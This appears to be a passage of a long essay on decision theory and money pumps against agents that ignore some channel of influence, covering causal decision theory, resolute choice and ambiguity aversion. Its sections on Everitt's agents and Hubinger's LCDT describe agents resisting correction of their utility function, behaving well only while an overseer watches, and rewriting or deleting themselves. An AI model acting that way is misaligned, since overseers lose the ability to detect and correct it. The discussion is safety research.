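A fully myopic agent doesn't resist being changed either, but in its case this isn't a mistake. An upgrade that makes it patient from tomorrow doesn't reduce its reward today, so it will install the upgrade for a cent. The agent is reflectively stable, but its myopia lasts only until someone offers it a trivial reward to give it up.

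Everitt and colleagues call a third kind of agent *hedonistic*, because it judges each future outcome by whatever utility function it will have at the time. In their example, a program that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it rewrite its utility function. A hedonistic program changes the function to give every position the highest possible value, while a realistic program leaves it alone because it predicts that the change would make it play worse chess. A hedonistic agent that discovered an unclaimed gain wouldn't need to claim it, because the agent could make itself perfectly satisfied without the gain.

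If designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also remove habits that they added for its long-term benefit. Trying options that seem worse usually lowers the agent's expected utility by its current beliefs, so it may change itself so that it never experiments. A seller might delete built-in price experiments like those that rescued the stuck seller.

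### When the agent has a false model

A failed prediction can lead an agent to correct a false model only if the agent notices the failure, as the fund did when it received a larger bill than it expected.

*Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) studies people who pay attention only to information that seems useful according to their own model. One of its examples is a patient who takes a medicine for colds and wants to know whether it is worth the money. Suppose 60% of colds clear up quickly with or without the medicine, but the patient is certain that only 20% do without it. A quick recovery is worth \$10 to her and the medicine costs \$2.

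She keeps track of the colds she treats and correctly learns that 60% of them clear up quickly. She concludes that the medicine is worth $0.4 \times \$10 = \$4$ per cold and keeps buying it. She could find out about untreated colds, for instance by watching a friend who never takes the medicine, but she thinks she already knows how often they clear up quickly. If she looked at ten untreated colds and six cleared up quickly, that result would be about 46 times as probable under the true rate as under the rate she believes.

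Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues use this kind of ratio to define when an error lasts. Let $\pi$ be the person's model and $\lambda$ the true one. The error is *attentionally unstable* if there is a positive probability that

$$\frac{P(\text{what the person notices} \mid \pi)}{P(\text{what the person notices} \mid \lambda)}$$

gets arbitrarily close to zero as the evidence accumulates. Otherwise it is *attentionally stable*. The patient's error is stable because the colds that would expose it are the ones that she ignores. If she had merely been unsure how fast untreated colds clear up, she would have kept track of them and discovered the truth.

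A more costly error isn't necessarily easier to notice. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues give the example of a family business that tracks its total profits. The business will probably notice if it is wrong about how much it sells at its current price, but it may never notice that it is wrong about how much it would sell at a different price, even if that mistake costs it more. The price-taking seller is in the same position, since its model is right about what happens when it sells 6 units but wrong about what would happen if it sold 4.

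They also find that people tend to keep using models that leave out something relevant, but tend to discover their error when they draw needless distinctions. A blind agent's error is to leave something out, so this is evidence against expecting it to correct itself. They cite, among other evidence, a study of Indonesian seaweed farmers who persistently ignored the size of the pods they planted, although they could have learned from their own harvests that size mattered.

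Their formal model assumes that a person's actions don't affect what there is to learn, so it doesn't directly cover a seller whose own output sets the price. But similar reasoning seems to apply. Suppose the seller's machines sometimes break down, so it sells only 5 units and the price rises to 7. Its records are then enough to work out the slope of the demand curve. But a seller that thinks its output doesn't affect the price needs only today's price to decide how much to make, so it has no reason to compare old prices with old output.

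Exploitation helps such an agent correct its model only if the loss shows up in figures that the agent already checks and can't easily explain away. The fund's bill meets both conditions. The middleman who became the seller's only customer also cut the seller's profit, but a low price doesn't contradict the seller's model, which treats prices as facts about the market.

### When only the rule of choice leaves something out

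An agent can have an accurate model, care about the results, and still leave something out when it chooses. It may see the problem when it thinks about the choice at another time. The best-studied example involves *causal decision theory*, under which an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects and treats as fixed whatever the act can't affect. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent takes both boxes, because the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty.

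*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a trade, called the *Adversarial Offer*, that makes such an agent lose money. A seller offers two boxes at \$1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put \$3 in each box that she expected it *not* to buy. Both know that her predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer wants to maximise its expected money and can't randomise in a way that the seller can't foresee.

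Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the buyer gives to her having predicted box 1 and box 2, and let $p_0$ be the probability that she predicted no purchase. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted box 1, and likewise for box 2, so

$$P(\text{money in box 1}) = p_0 + p_2, \qquad P(\text{money in box 2}) = p_0 + p_1.$$

The two probabilities add up to $1 + p_0$, which is at least 1. At least one box must therefore have a probability of one half or more. To a causal decision theorist, that box is worth at least $\tfrac{1}{2} \times \$3 - \$1 = \$0.50$. The buyer will want to buy a box whatever it thinks the seller predicted:

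| What the buyer thinks she predicted | Chance of money in box 1 | Chance of money in box 2 | Expected gain from the better box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly box 1 | 0 | 1 | \$2.00 |
| Box 1 or box 2, equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | \$0.50 |
| Certainly no purchase | 1 | 1 | \$2.00 |

But whichever box it buys, she foresaw the purchase with probability 0.75 and left that box empty. The purchase is really worth

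$$0.25 \times \$3 - \$1 = -\$0.25.$$

The buyer agrees with this figure as soon as it has paid, because it then treats its purchase as evidence about what she predicted.

The link that the buyer ignores is different from the seller's effect on the price or the forecaster's effect on the shops. The seller of the boxes has already made her prediction, and the purchase doesn't cause it. The buyer therefore overlooks no effect of its act. It overlooks the fact that its act and her prediction have a common source, which is the way the buyer makes decisions. *Evidential decision theory*, which tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome, takes this into account and recommends buying nothing. (An agent that reliably declines will usually be walking away from two boxes with \$3 in each.)

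### Paying to avoid tomorrow's choice

The average loss of \$0.25 isn't guaranteed, since the buyer sometimes gets a full box. Oesterheld and Conitzer turn it into a certain loss by adding an earlier decision. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the buyer the two boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for \$0.20. She doesn't try to predict whether the buyer will accept Monday's offer, and the buyer can't bind itself on Monday to a particular choice on Tuesday.

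A causal decision theorist pays \$0.20 on Monday to cancel Tuesday's purchase, because it treats that purchase as something it can predict but not control. It knows that it will buy a box and, like any outside observer, thinks the box will probably be empty. It therefore expects to lose \$0.25 on average if it doesn't cancel, which is more than the \$0.20 fee. It could have kept all its money by refusing both offers.

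This is a money pump, and it meets Gustafsson's condition that the victim must know the whole set-up in advance, because the buyer knows all the rules. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a third party could make the prediction and fill the boxes, so that the seller knows no more about their contents than the buyer.

So the buyer is under reflective pressure on Monday. It would pay up to \$0.25 for someone to enforce a promise not to buy on Tuesday, and if the enforcement were free, the buyer would save the \$0.20.

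But this doesn't mean that the buyer wants to start taking the prediction into account. Suppose it could bind itself on Monday to *any* choice on Tuesday. The seller has already made her prediction, so nothing the buyer does on Monday can affect it. By the same calculation that favored buying on Tuesday, committing to buy seems to be worth at least \$0.50. The buyer would therefore commit to buying a box, and if the seller foresaw that just as well, the buyer would lose \$0.25 on average. On Monday the buyer objects to the purchase only as long as it treats it as something it will do later and can't choose now.

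The day of the decision matters because a commitment made on Saturday, before the seller studies the buyer, would affect her prediction. Committing to buy a box would then be worth −\$0.25 and committing to buy nothing would be worth \$0, so the buyer would commit to buying nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe the same pattern in Newcomb's problem, where a causal decision theorist would pay to commit itself to one box before the predictor observes it, but not afterwards. A causal agent that rewrote its own decision rule would therefore have a reason to take into account predictions based on what people learn about it after the change, but not predictions based on what they already knew.

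### Demski's Dutch book

Demski found a more general way to exploit the same change of viewpoint. Write $\mathrm{cdt}(a)$ for the payoff that an agent expects from act $a$ when it considers only the act's effects, and $\mathrm{edt}(a)$ for the payoff that it would expect if it learned that it was going to do $a$. Suppose that $\mathrm{cdt}(a)$ is the larger and that the agent thinks it might do $a$. Just before the agent decides, a bookmaker sells it a bet that pays

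$$\mathrm{cdt}(a) - U$$

if it does $a$, where $U$ is the payoff it then gets from the original decision. If it does anything else, the bet is void. (If $\mathrm{edt}(a)$ is larger, the bookmaker reverses the signs.)

Before deciding, the agent values the bet at $P(a)\,(\mathrm{cdt}(a) - \mathrm{edt}(a))$, which is positive, so it will pay some price for it. At the moment of decision, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for half that price. When the agent considers doing $a$, it expects $U$ to equal $\mathrm{cdt}(a)$, so the bet looks worthless, and the bet is void if it does anything else. The agent therefore sells the bet back whatever it decides to do, and loses half the price for certain.

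In the Adversarial Offer, suppose the buyer thinks it is equally likely to choose either box. Box 1 is then worth \$0.50 on the causal calculation and −\$0.25 given that the buyer chooses it. The bet pays the buyer \$1.50 if it buys box 1 and finds it empty, and costs it \$1.50 if it finds the money. In advance this is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.75 \times \$1.50 - 0.25 \times \$1.50) \approx \$0.38.$$

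The buyer pays \$0.20 for the bet, sells it back for \$0.10 when it chooses a box, and has lost \$0.10.

One objection is that by the time the agent sells, it has learned what it is going to do. Demski replies that the agent makes no new observation between the two trades. Even if it did learn something, it should never have bought a bet that it would want to sell back no matter what it learned. The bookmaker doesn't have inside information either, because the scheme needs only the agent's own estimates.

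More seriously, as Demski acknowledges, the argument works only if the agent gives the act a probability above zero. An agent that is certain it will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem won't pay anything for a bet on taking one, and the two calculations agree on the act that it does take. A critic also considered an agent that does each act by accident with a small probability. A bet on an act it doesn't intend has value only because of these accidents, but the agent sells the bet back as part of the act it does intend, when the bet is void anyway, so it isn't certain to lose.

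Demski answers that causal decision theory is supposed to give good advice to all kinds of agents, including those that are unsure what they will do, and that it advises some of them to accept a Dutch book. He claims that an agent's two estimates should agree for any act it might actually do, but he doesn't conclude that agents should switch to evidential decision theory. He also concedes that less likely acts bring the bookmaker less money, so an agent with limited time to think might reasonably tolerate some disagreement between its estimates for those acts.

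### How causal decision theorists reply

The seller of the boxes doesn't need to predict the buyer very accurately to profit, although some defenders of causal decision theory doubt that anyone could predict a rational agent well enough. If she is right 55% of the time and puts \$2.10 in a box instead of \$3, the buyer still thinks that the better box is worth at least \$0.05 more than its price, but loses about \$0.06 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that most people follow exploitable patterns when they play rock-paper-scissors. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

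Tossing a coin that the seller can't predict would protect the buyer, because each box would then contain money half the time. However, a causal decision theorist has no reason to toss a coin unless the two boxes look equally good. The seller can also discourage coin tossing by emptying both boxes if she sees the buyer do it.

Other defenders accept that the buyer pays on Monday but deny that this shows a fault. They argue that an agent's preferences about a choice can reasonably change after some event. In Newcomb's problem, the event is the predictor's observation of the agent, after which the agent can no longer influence what is in the box. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this defence for Newcomb's problem. But no such event happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer cannot control the prediction on either day, and its preferences change only because the choice has become its present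 choice on Tuesday.

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends causal decision theory against a related example, Arif Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance. An agent can take an opaque box alone or together with an empty transparent box. The opaque box contains \$100 if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box. The agent must then bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins \$25 or loses \$75, and betting that it was wrong wins \$75 or loses \$25.

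When the agent has to bet, it will sensibly bet that the prediction was right. If it expected to do so and took only the opaque box, it ends up with \$125. But it knows that the box was probably already full, and that taking both boxes and then betting *against* the predictor would then have earned \$175. Ahmed considers this a failure of causal decision theory, because the agent knowingly makes a worse series of choices than it could have made.

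Schwarz replies that the agent could not have chosen the better series, because it controls only its present choice and should treat its later choices like those of another person. Two people who defect in a prisoner's dilemma would both have done better by cooperating, but that doesn't show that either chose wrongly, because neither controls what the other does. If the agent had taken both boxes, it would still have bet on the predictor and ended up with \$25.

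Schwarz isn't discussing the Adversarial Offer, and the agent in Ahmed's example comes out \$125 ahead, whereas the buyer on Monday has a certain loss. But his argument seems to carry over. If the buyer can't control what it does on Tuesday, paying \$0.20 is the best it can do. This may clear the buyer of irrationality, but it doesn't remove the reflective pressure. Anyone would want to restrain another person who was about to waste their money, and on Schwarz's view the buyer stands in much the same relation to itself on Tuesday. (Some causalists would rather modify their rule for choosing than defend the payment.)

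### An agent that assumes it influences nobody

The causal decision theorist ignores the prediction as a by-product of its rule, but AI designers might use a similar rule on purpose. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), Hubinger and a co-author propose "lonely" causal decision theory, or LCDT. An LCDT agent starts with a causal diagram of its situation and cuts the last arrow in every path from its present decision to another agent's decision or to one of its own later decisions. It replaces the missing influence with a fixed estimate of what it was likely to do. It therefore chooses as if everyone else will behave the same way whatever it does.

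LCDT is meant to prevent deception, since an agent has no reason to mislead somebody whose behaviour it takes as fixed. In one test problem, an agent can't tell whether an overseer is watching. If it misbehaves while she watches, it earns 1 and the run ends, but if it misbehaves unobserved, it earns 4. An ordinary causal agent will behave well some of the time to try to get past the overseer. The LCDT agent assumes that nothing it does will affect her, so it misbehaves immediately, and its designers can see the problem and correct it during training. One drawback is that an LCDT agent can't ask a person to open a door, because it assumes that asking makes no difference.

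Readers disagreed about whether such an agent falsely believes it can't influence others or just doesn't care that it can. The post says the agent *believes* it can't. One commenter objected that an agent clever enough to build a causal diagram would notice the missing arrows. Hubinger replied that the agent should know these influences exist, and "just shouldn't care about that". It keeps and improves an accurate model, and cuts the arrows only when it makes a decision.

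Another commenter illustrated the difficulty with the example of an LCDT agent that considers burning a kite somebody is flying. The agent has to assume that this person will be just as likely as before to steer the kite to the left, even though the kite will be gone. Hubinger accepted that the agent's picture of the world is incoherent at that moment, but thought this harmless for the tasks he had in mind, because the agent learns from the accurate model.

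If Hubinger's description is right, the LCDT agent can predict the effects that it ignores when it chooses. Asked at another time what would happen if it burned the kite, it would say that the owner would be angry. Its values can also include other people's behaviour. It may want the door open, for example, and then it does worse by its own standard when it doesn't ask. So it most resembles the seller that cares about profit but treats the price as fixed when it chooses, and that seller would pay for an upgrade.

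The LCDT agent won't choose to start using the channel, because it uses its current rule to decide whether to change that rule. An upgrade would help only by changing its later decisions, which are among the decisions it assumes it can't influence. By contrast, the causal decision theorist knows on Monday that paying \$0.20 will change what it does on Tuesday. Hubinger and his co-author tested a variant of LCDT that cuts the arrows one decision later, and concluded that it would rewrite itself in almost every test problem where it could.

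An LCDT agent also has no reason to resist an upgrade, for the same reason as Everitt's ignorant agent. According to the post, it would do whatever takes the least effort, which is usually to leave itself alone. But if somebody pays it a cent to install a program that restores the missing arrows, it would do better to accept. The commenter with the kite gave a similar example, in which the agent deletes itself to free up disk space because it assumes that its future self will go on producing the same output. Hubinger answered that it would do this in training too, where its designers could correct it. Training may be enough to correct deletion, but a bribe might not be offered until after training.

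The protection against self-modification depends on which parts of the diagram the designers, or the agent's own learning process, label as agents. An LCDT agent may recognise that it can't influence "my future self" and still see a benefit in changing a few logic gates in a processor, if its diagram doesn't mark that processor as the place where its future self makes decisions. It can also change the effects of people's decisions without influencing the decisions themselves. If it expects somebody to press button A, it can swap the wires so that button A does what button B used to do.

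The same gaps affect *successors*, the agents that an LCDT agent might build or leave behind. The agent sees no benefit in influencing a successor's decisions if its diagram labels the successor as an agent, but it can value the successor like any other tool if the diagram represents it as ordinary machinery. The post adds that an LCDT agent could begin a long project, such as a paperclip factory, if it already expected its later self to continue the work. It would be making progress that its later self could use, not trying to persuade its later self to continue.

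Hubinger's main proposal for using LCDT avoids most of these situations. The agent would only simulate what a wise adviser would do and then do the same, so it wouldn't need to influence anybody. But a commenter pointed out that a sufficiently accurate simulation of an adviser may itself contain something that counts as an agent. The LCDT agent would then misjudge how changes to its own simulation affect the result, and Hubinger agreed that this was a real concern. The commenter also argued that an agent that is completely indifferent to its influence on other agents seems unable to reliably avoid creating one. If an LCDT agent produced a full agent as a side effect of its work, it would have no objection to what that agent decided.

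## Ways to stop the losses without optimising the channel

An agent with a reason to change itself may be able to stop its losses by refusing the trades that cause them, whereas the fifth premise of the argument for self-repair says that the change that stops the loss is to optimise the ignored channel. The buyer who pays \$0.20 on Monday to avoid Tuesday's boxes could keep the money by refusing both offers, and the fund that lost 55 on its order could have stayed out of the market. If an agent can find a rule for refusing such trades that takes little effort to follow, it can stop the losses and remain partial.

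### Looking ahead

An agent with foresight predicts its later choices and takes them into account now. The half-weight agent, which paid 1 to schedule a task and 0.5 to cancel it, would have refused the first trade if it had foreseen the second. Even agents with faultless preferences sometimes need foresight. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes an endless series of offers that each add to the agent's money, but an agent that accepts them all must give everything back and pay a penalty. An agent that looks ahead won't accept them all, even though each offer looks good by itself.

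Exploiters can get round foresight by asking for the payment first. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, do this with the Upfront Money Pump, which works on the job candidate of 1955. The candidate holds a full professorship and prefers it to the associate post, the associate post to the assistant post, and the assistant post to the full professorship. The dean announces three offers in advance, and accepting one ends the matter. The candidate can first pay \$20 to keep the full professorship. If they refuse, they can swap it for the associate post, and if they refuse that too, for the assistant post.

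The candidate works backwards from the last offer:

| Offer | Result of accepting | Expected result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | assistant post | full professorship | accept |
| Second | associate post | assistant post | accept |
| First | full professorship, less \$20 | associate post | accept |

So the candidate pays \$20 for a contract they could have kept by refusing all three offers. If the series of offers is longer and a one-cent difference never changes their preferences, the same reasoning leads them to pay more than \$1 million.

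An older pump also worked against candidates with foresight, but it assumed that the candidate would still trust their own judgement after making a foolish choice. Critics doubted this, since someone who has just blundered may expect to blunder again. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz need to assume only that the candidate will choose sensibly if all their earlier choices were sensible. Suppose that refusing the first two offers were sensible. The candidate would then take the assistant post, but they would have preferred the associate post they could have had by accepting the second offer. Refusing that offer would therefore have been a mistake, so they would accept it and get the associate post. But they would rather have the full professorship at a cost of \$20, which the first offer would have given them, so refusing the first offer would also have been a mistake.

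The same trick works on the half-weight agent. Suppose it has already scheduled the task, which it values at 2 today but will value at −1 tomorrow, and a trader offers to let it cancel for free tomorrow. The agent foresees that it would cancel, so it pays her 1 today to withdraw the offer. If it had refused both trades, it would have done the task and kept the 1.

Foresight also counts as using a channel, because the agent considers how its decision will affect its own later choices. It does nothing about the other channels. The fund places a single order, so it has no later choice to foresee and loses as much as before.

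### Keeping to a plan

The candidate would lose nothing if they decided at the start to refuse every offer and then did so. Philosophers call this *resolute choice*, which means following the plan one has adopted even where one would otherwise choose differently. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all.

| Version | What is supposed to hold the agent to its plan | Gustafsson's objection |
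|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | It follows the plan against its own preference | Choosing against everything you care about, on balance, is irrational |
| Revision | Adopting the plan changes its preferences | If the old preferences had to go, the money-pump argument against them was right |
| Constraint | Adopting the plan leaves it unable to deviate | People who have made a plan can still break it |
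| Second-order | It has a higher-level preference for being steadfast | That preference belongs with the agent's other preferences |
| Fine-grained | It cares about keeping to the plan as well as about the contracts | Having made a plan is no reason to follow it once the original reasons have gone |
| Conservative | It follows the plan unless it prefers not to | This doesn't stop the upfront pump, and where the agent has no preference, deviating isn't irrational |

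Thornley's rule for agents with incomplete preferences is close to the conservative version.

Most of these objections rest on what Gustafsson calls *Decision-Tree Separability*, the principle that what it is rational to choose depends only on what the agent can still reach. The candidate made the plan to avoid paying \$20, but by the third offer nobody is asking for \$20. The candidate is now choosing between a full professorship and an assistant post, and prefers the assistant post.

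Defenders reply that this looks at the agent at the wrong moment. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, quotes the philosopher David Gauthier's view that committing oneself can be rational because one's life goes better for it, even if another act would be better when the time comes. Edward McClennen, who developed the theory of resolute choice, treats the agent's present and later selves as cooperating parties. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, the agent can defend its plan both when making it and when carrying it out, because planning saves resources that the agent values at both times. The candidate, for example, wants the \$20 throughout. Gustafsson answers that the saving explains why the candidate would adopt the plan but not why they would keep to it after the danger has passed.

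The dispute about rationality matters less for an agent that can rewrite itself. If it considers the whole series of offers in advance, it can see that a program that keeps to its plans will end up \$20 richer. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) calls psychological feasibility a fundamental problem for the theory, but keeping to a plan might be easier for a program that stores its plans and checks them before acting than it is for a person. Gustafsson says in a forum comment that he doesn't see why looking only forward should be less plausible for artificial agents than for others.

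His objection about extra options is more practical. The original set-up didn't include the option of binding oneself or changing one's preferences, and doing either may cost money. If installing the planning rule cost the candidate \$30, they would do better to pay the dean his \$20. An agent that expects many such offers would still gain from the rule.

Resolute choice does not involve optimising the ignored channel. A program can refuse a known series of offers without weighing its own effect on prices or anyone's expectations.

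### Ratifying, randomising and choosing whole policies

Foresight and plans can't help an agent that loses money on a single choice, as the causal decision theorist does in the Adversarial Offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several changes to causal decision theory that might stop this loss without giving up its central idea of ignoring whatever the act doesn't cause.

One change is to require that choices be ratifiable, meaning that a choice still looks best to an agent who knows it will make it. None of the buyer's three options passes this test. If the buyer knows it will buy box 1, box 2 looks better, and vice versa. Buying nothing is the only safe option, but it fails too, because if the buyer knows it will buy nothing, both boxes are probably full and it would rather buy one.

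**Tossing a coin** that the seller can't predict would be ratifiable, but if she leaves both boxes empty whenever she expects a toss, once again no option is ratifiable. In this variant an ordinary causal decision theorist may keep its money, because it may suspect that both boxes are empty. But the seller can overcome this suspicion by offering more. A buyer who thinks there is an even chance that both boxes are empty will still pay \$1 for the better box if a full box holds \$6. If the seller wrongly leaves money in the purchased box only 10% of the time, she pays out an average of \$0.60 per sale, less than the \$1 she charges.

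Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider resolute choice applied to causal decision theory, where the buyer follows on Tuesday the policy it would have committed to on Monday. This buyer never pays the \$0.20 fee, because refusing both offers is better than paying the fee and getting nothing. But on Monday it would have committed to buying a box, so it buys one on Tuesday and loses an average of \$0.25 instead of a certain \$0.20.

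It is also hard to say from what moment the agent should choose its policy. Suppose it evaluates policies from just before its first decision in a situation. On Thursday the agent decides whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday a predictor scans its brain, and on Saturday it faces Newcomb's problem. Before Thursday's decision, its policy could still affect the scan, so the agent takes one box. If nobody had offered the peppermint, its first decision would have come after the scan, and it would have taken both boxes.

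### Assuming the worst

The most promising change is to let the buyer hold several probability distributions and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. One distribution gives box 1 only a 25% chance of containing money, and another gives box 2 the same chance. Each box is worth −\$0.25 in its worst case, and buying nothing is worth \$0, so the buyer declines both. On Monday it knows that it will decline on Tuesday, so it has no reason to pay the fee either.

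This buyer still ignores the link between its choice and the prediction. In Newcomb's problem it takes both boxes, because that earns 5 more than taking one under every distribution. The caution that makes it decline the Adversarial Offer also makes it turn down good bargains. Suppose a different seller tossed a coin to decide which of the two boxes to fill, and didn't say so. Buying either box would earn \$0.50 on average, but a buyer who didn't know how the seller chose might refuse both.

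This kind of caution also creates a new way to lose money. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) studies agents that care whether they know the odds of a bet. Suppose an agent holds a ticket that pays \$100 if a fair coin has landed heads. Somebody has also drawn a ball from an urn in which between 30% and 70% of the balls are red and the rest are black. Judging by the worst case, the agent values its ticket at \$50 and would value a similar ticket on red, or one on black, at \$30.

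The agent is now about to learn whether the coin and the ball match, where heads matches red and tails matches black. If they match, its ticket pays exactly when the ball is red, and if they don't, it pays exactly when the ball is black. Either way the agent will value the ticket at \$30, so it expects to lose \$20 by learning this.

A trader says she will reveal the answer and then offer \$35 for the ticket, unless the agent pays her \$10 to keep quiet. The agent foresees that it would accept the \$35. It pays, because a \$50 ticket minus \$10 leaves it with \$40. It could have kept the ticket for free by turning down both offers.

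Elga and Gustafsson prove that this can happen to any agent that would pay a small amount to get known odds instead of unknown ones, or the reverse. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent represents uncertainty. It assumes that the agent can rank all its options consistently at any one time, that it disregards possibilities its evidence has ruled out, and that its tastes don't change. It uses only the restricted kind of backward induction that the upfront pump needs. A second version covers agents that don't look ahead, including those that pick the best available plan without considering whether they will stick to it.

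*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) reports a similar earlier result by Epstein and Le Breton. Under some minimal assumptions, every rule other than maximising expected utility leads agents to abandon plans they once thought best. The usual response is to give such agents foresight, but foresight makes the agent pay for the trader's silence.

A resolute agent avoids exploitation, since it could plan to hear the news and keep the ticket anyway. Elga and Gustafsson cite critics of resolute choice but don't offer a new argument against it. They also accept that showing exploitable agents to be irrational requires further argument, including a proof that suitable agents without these attitudes are safe from exploitation.

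### Predicting the effect without trying to cause it

A simpler remedy for the fund and the traffic service is to predict what a choice will do through the channel and use the prediction only to decide whether to go ahead with it.

In the earlier notation, the agent first picks its preferred choice as if the current condition $y$ were fixed,

$$\hat{x} \in \arg\max_x J(x, y),$$

and then carries it out only if $J(\hat{x}, g(\hat{x}))$ is at least what it would get by refusing. The first step ignores the channel and the second one checks the result.

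The fund's usual order of 10 units would cost 5 more than the units are worth to it, so the fund now cancels the order. A less drastic rule is to buy one unit at a time and stop when the next unit would bring no gain. The table shows the fund's gain or loss under each rule, both when it trades alone and when a trader who knows the rule buys first.

| The fund's rule | Nobody trades ahead | A trader buys first |
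|---|---|---|
| Order as if the price were fixed | −5 | −55 |
| Cancel any order that would lose money | 0 | 0 |
| Buy unit by unit while there is a gain | 10 | 3 |

Against the second rule, the trader gains nothing by buying early, because the fund won't place its order. Against the third, the trader does best by buying 2 units first, which earns it 4. The fund still makes a profit, but a smaller one than it would have made without the trader.

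Such a check stops money pumps in general, as long as the agent's predictions are right and its standard of success stays the same from one trade to the next. Each trade it accepts then leaves it at least as well off as before, so no series of trades can leave it worse off than refusing them all. The half-weight agent doesn't meet the second condition, because its standard changes overnight.

The check does not prevent forgone gains. The sole seller correctly predicts that selling 6 units will bring a price of 6 and a profit of 18. It goes ahead because that beats selling nothing, and so misses the profit of 24 it could have made. It also accepts the middleman's price of 3, since a profit of 4.5 is better than none.

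The buyer in the Adversarial Offer could use a similar check. On Tuesday it would pick the box that looks better by the causal calculation, then ask what an onlooker would expect it to gain from buying that box. The answer is −\$0.25, so it would decline, and on Monday it would have no reason to pay to avoid the offer. The ordinary causal buyer already makes the right prediction on Monday, but it loses money because it doesn't use that prediction on Tuesday. In Newcomb's problem the same check would approve taking both boxes, which earns 5 instead of nothing, so the agent would still miss the 10.

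**The traffic service** cannot publish an accurate forecast, because a low forecast makes the probability of a jam 0.9 and a high one makes it 0.1. Suppose it publishes 0.9, knowing that drivers will then avoid the bridge. It can keep publishing forecasts as usual but refuse to trade contracts at 0.9. It could also trade privately at 0.1 and break even, but only if drivers never see that price. If they treated it as the forecast, they would take the bridge and the probability of a jam would rise to 0.9.

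A public offer can be safe if the gap between its buying and selling prices is wide enough. If the service buys contracts only at 0.1 or less and sells them only at 0.9 or more, nobody can profit from it on average, whatever it publishes. However, hardly anyone will trade at those prices.

Refusing bets doesn't improve the service's published forecasts, which are still off by 0.8. Caution could reduce this error without the service trying to influence drivers. If the service treats the probability as a fixed fact that might be either 0.1 or 0.9, and wants to minimise its worst expected error, it will publish 0.5. A full forecaster would also publish 0.5, but because of how the forecast affects drivers.

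### Is refusing a trade already a use of the channel?

A fund that cancels its order because its own buying would raise the price no longer seems to be ignoring that channel, since an ignored channel by definition plays no part in how the agent chooses. Making a check stricter can also gradually turn it into optimisation. The mildest check compares an order with buying nothing. A stricter one might reject any order if a different size would earn more, so only the best orders would pass. The fund that buys unit by unit already gains 10, the same as a full agent.

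The other answer is that the fund never trades in order to move the price. This matters where moving the price is profitable. In the market where each purchase raises the price by 2 and each sale lowers it by 1, a full agent can make 35 by buying 10 units and selling them again. A fund that has no use for the asset, and picks its orders as if the price were fixed, would never propose the purchase, so its check would have nothing to approve. A designer who wants to prevent manipulation has good reason to care more about this than about the definition.

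The second answer holds only if the agent picks its orders as if the check didn't exist. A fund that planned around the check might first push the price down by other means so that its order would pass. It would then be steering the price because of the check.

Whether the agent would want the check depends on its values. A fund that cares about its money has reason to install it, but would still have reason to optimise the channel after the exploitation stopped, because the model that predicts a loss of 5 on 10 units also predicts a gain of 10 on 4 units. A fund that judges itself only by what the units would have cost at the starting price has no reason to do either, so its owners would have to install the check.
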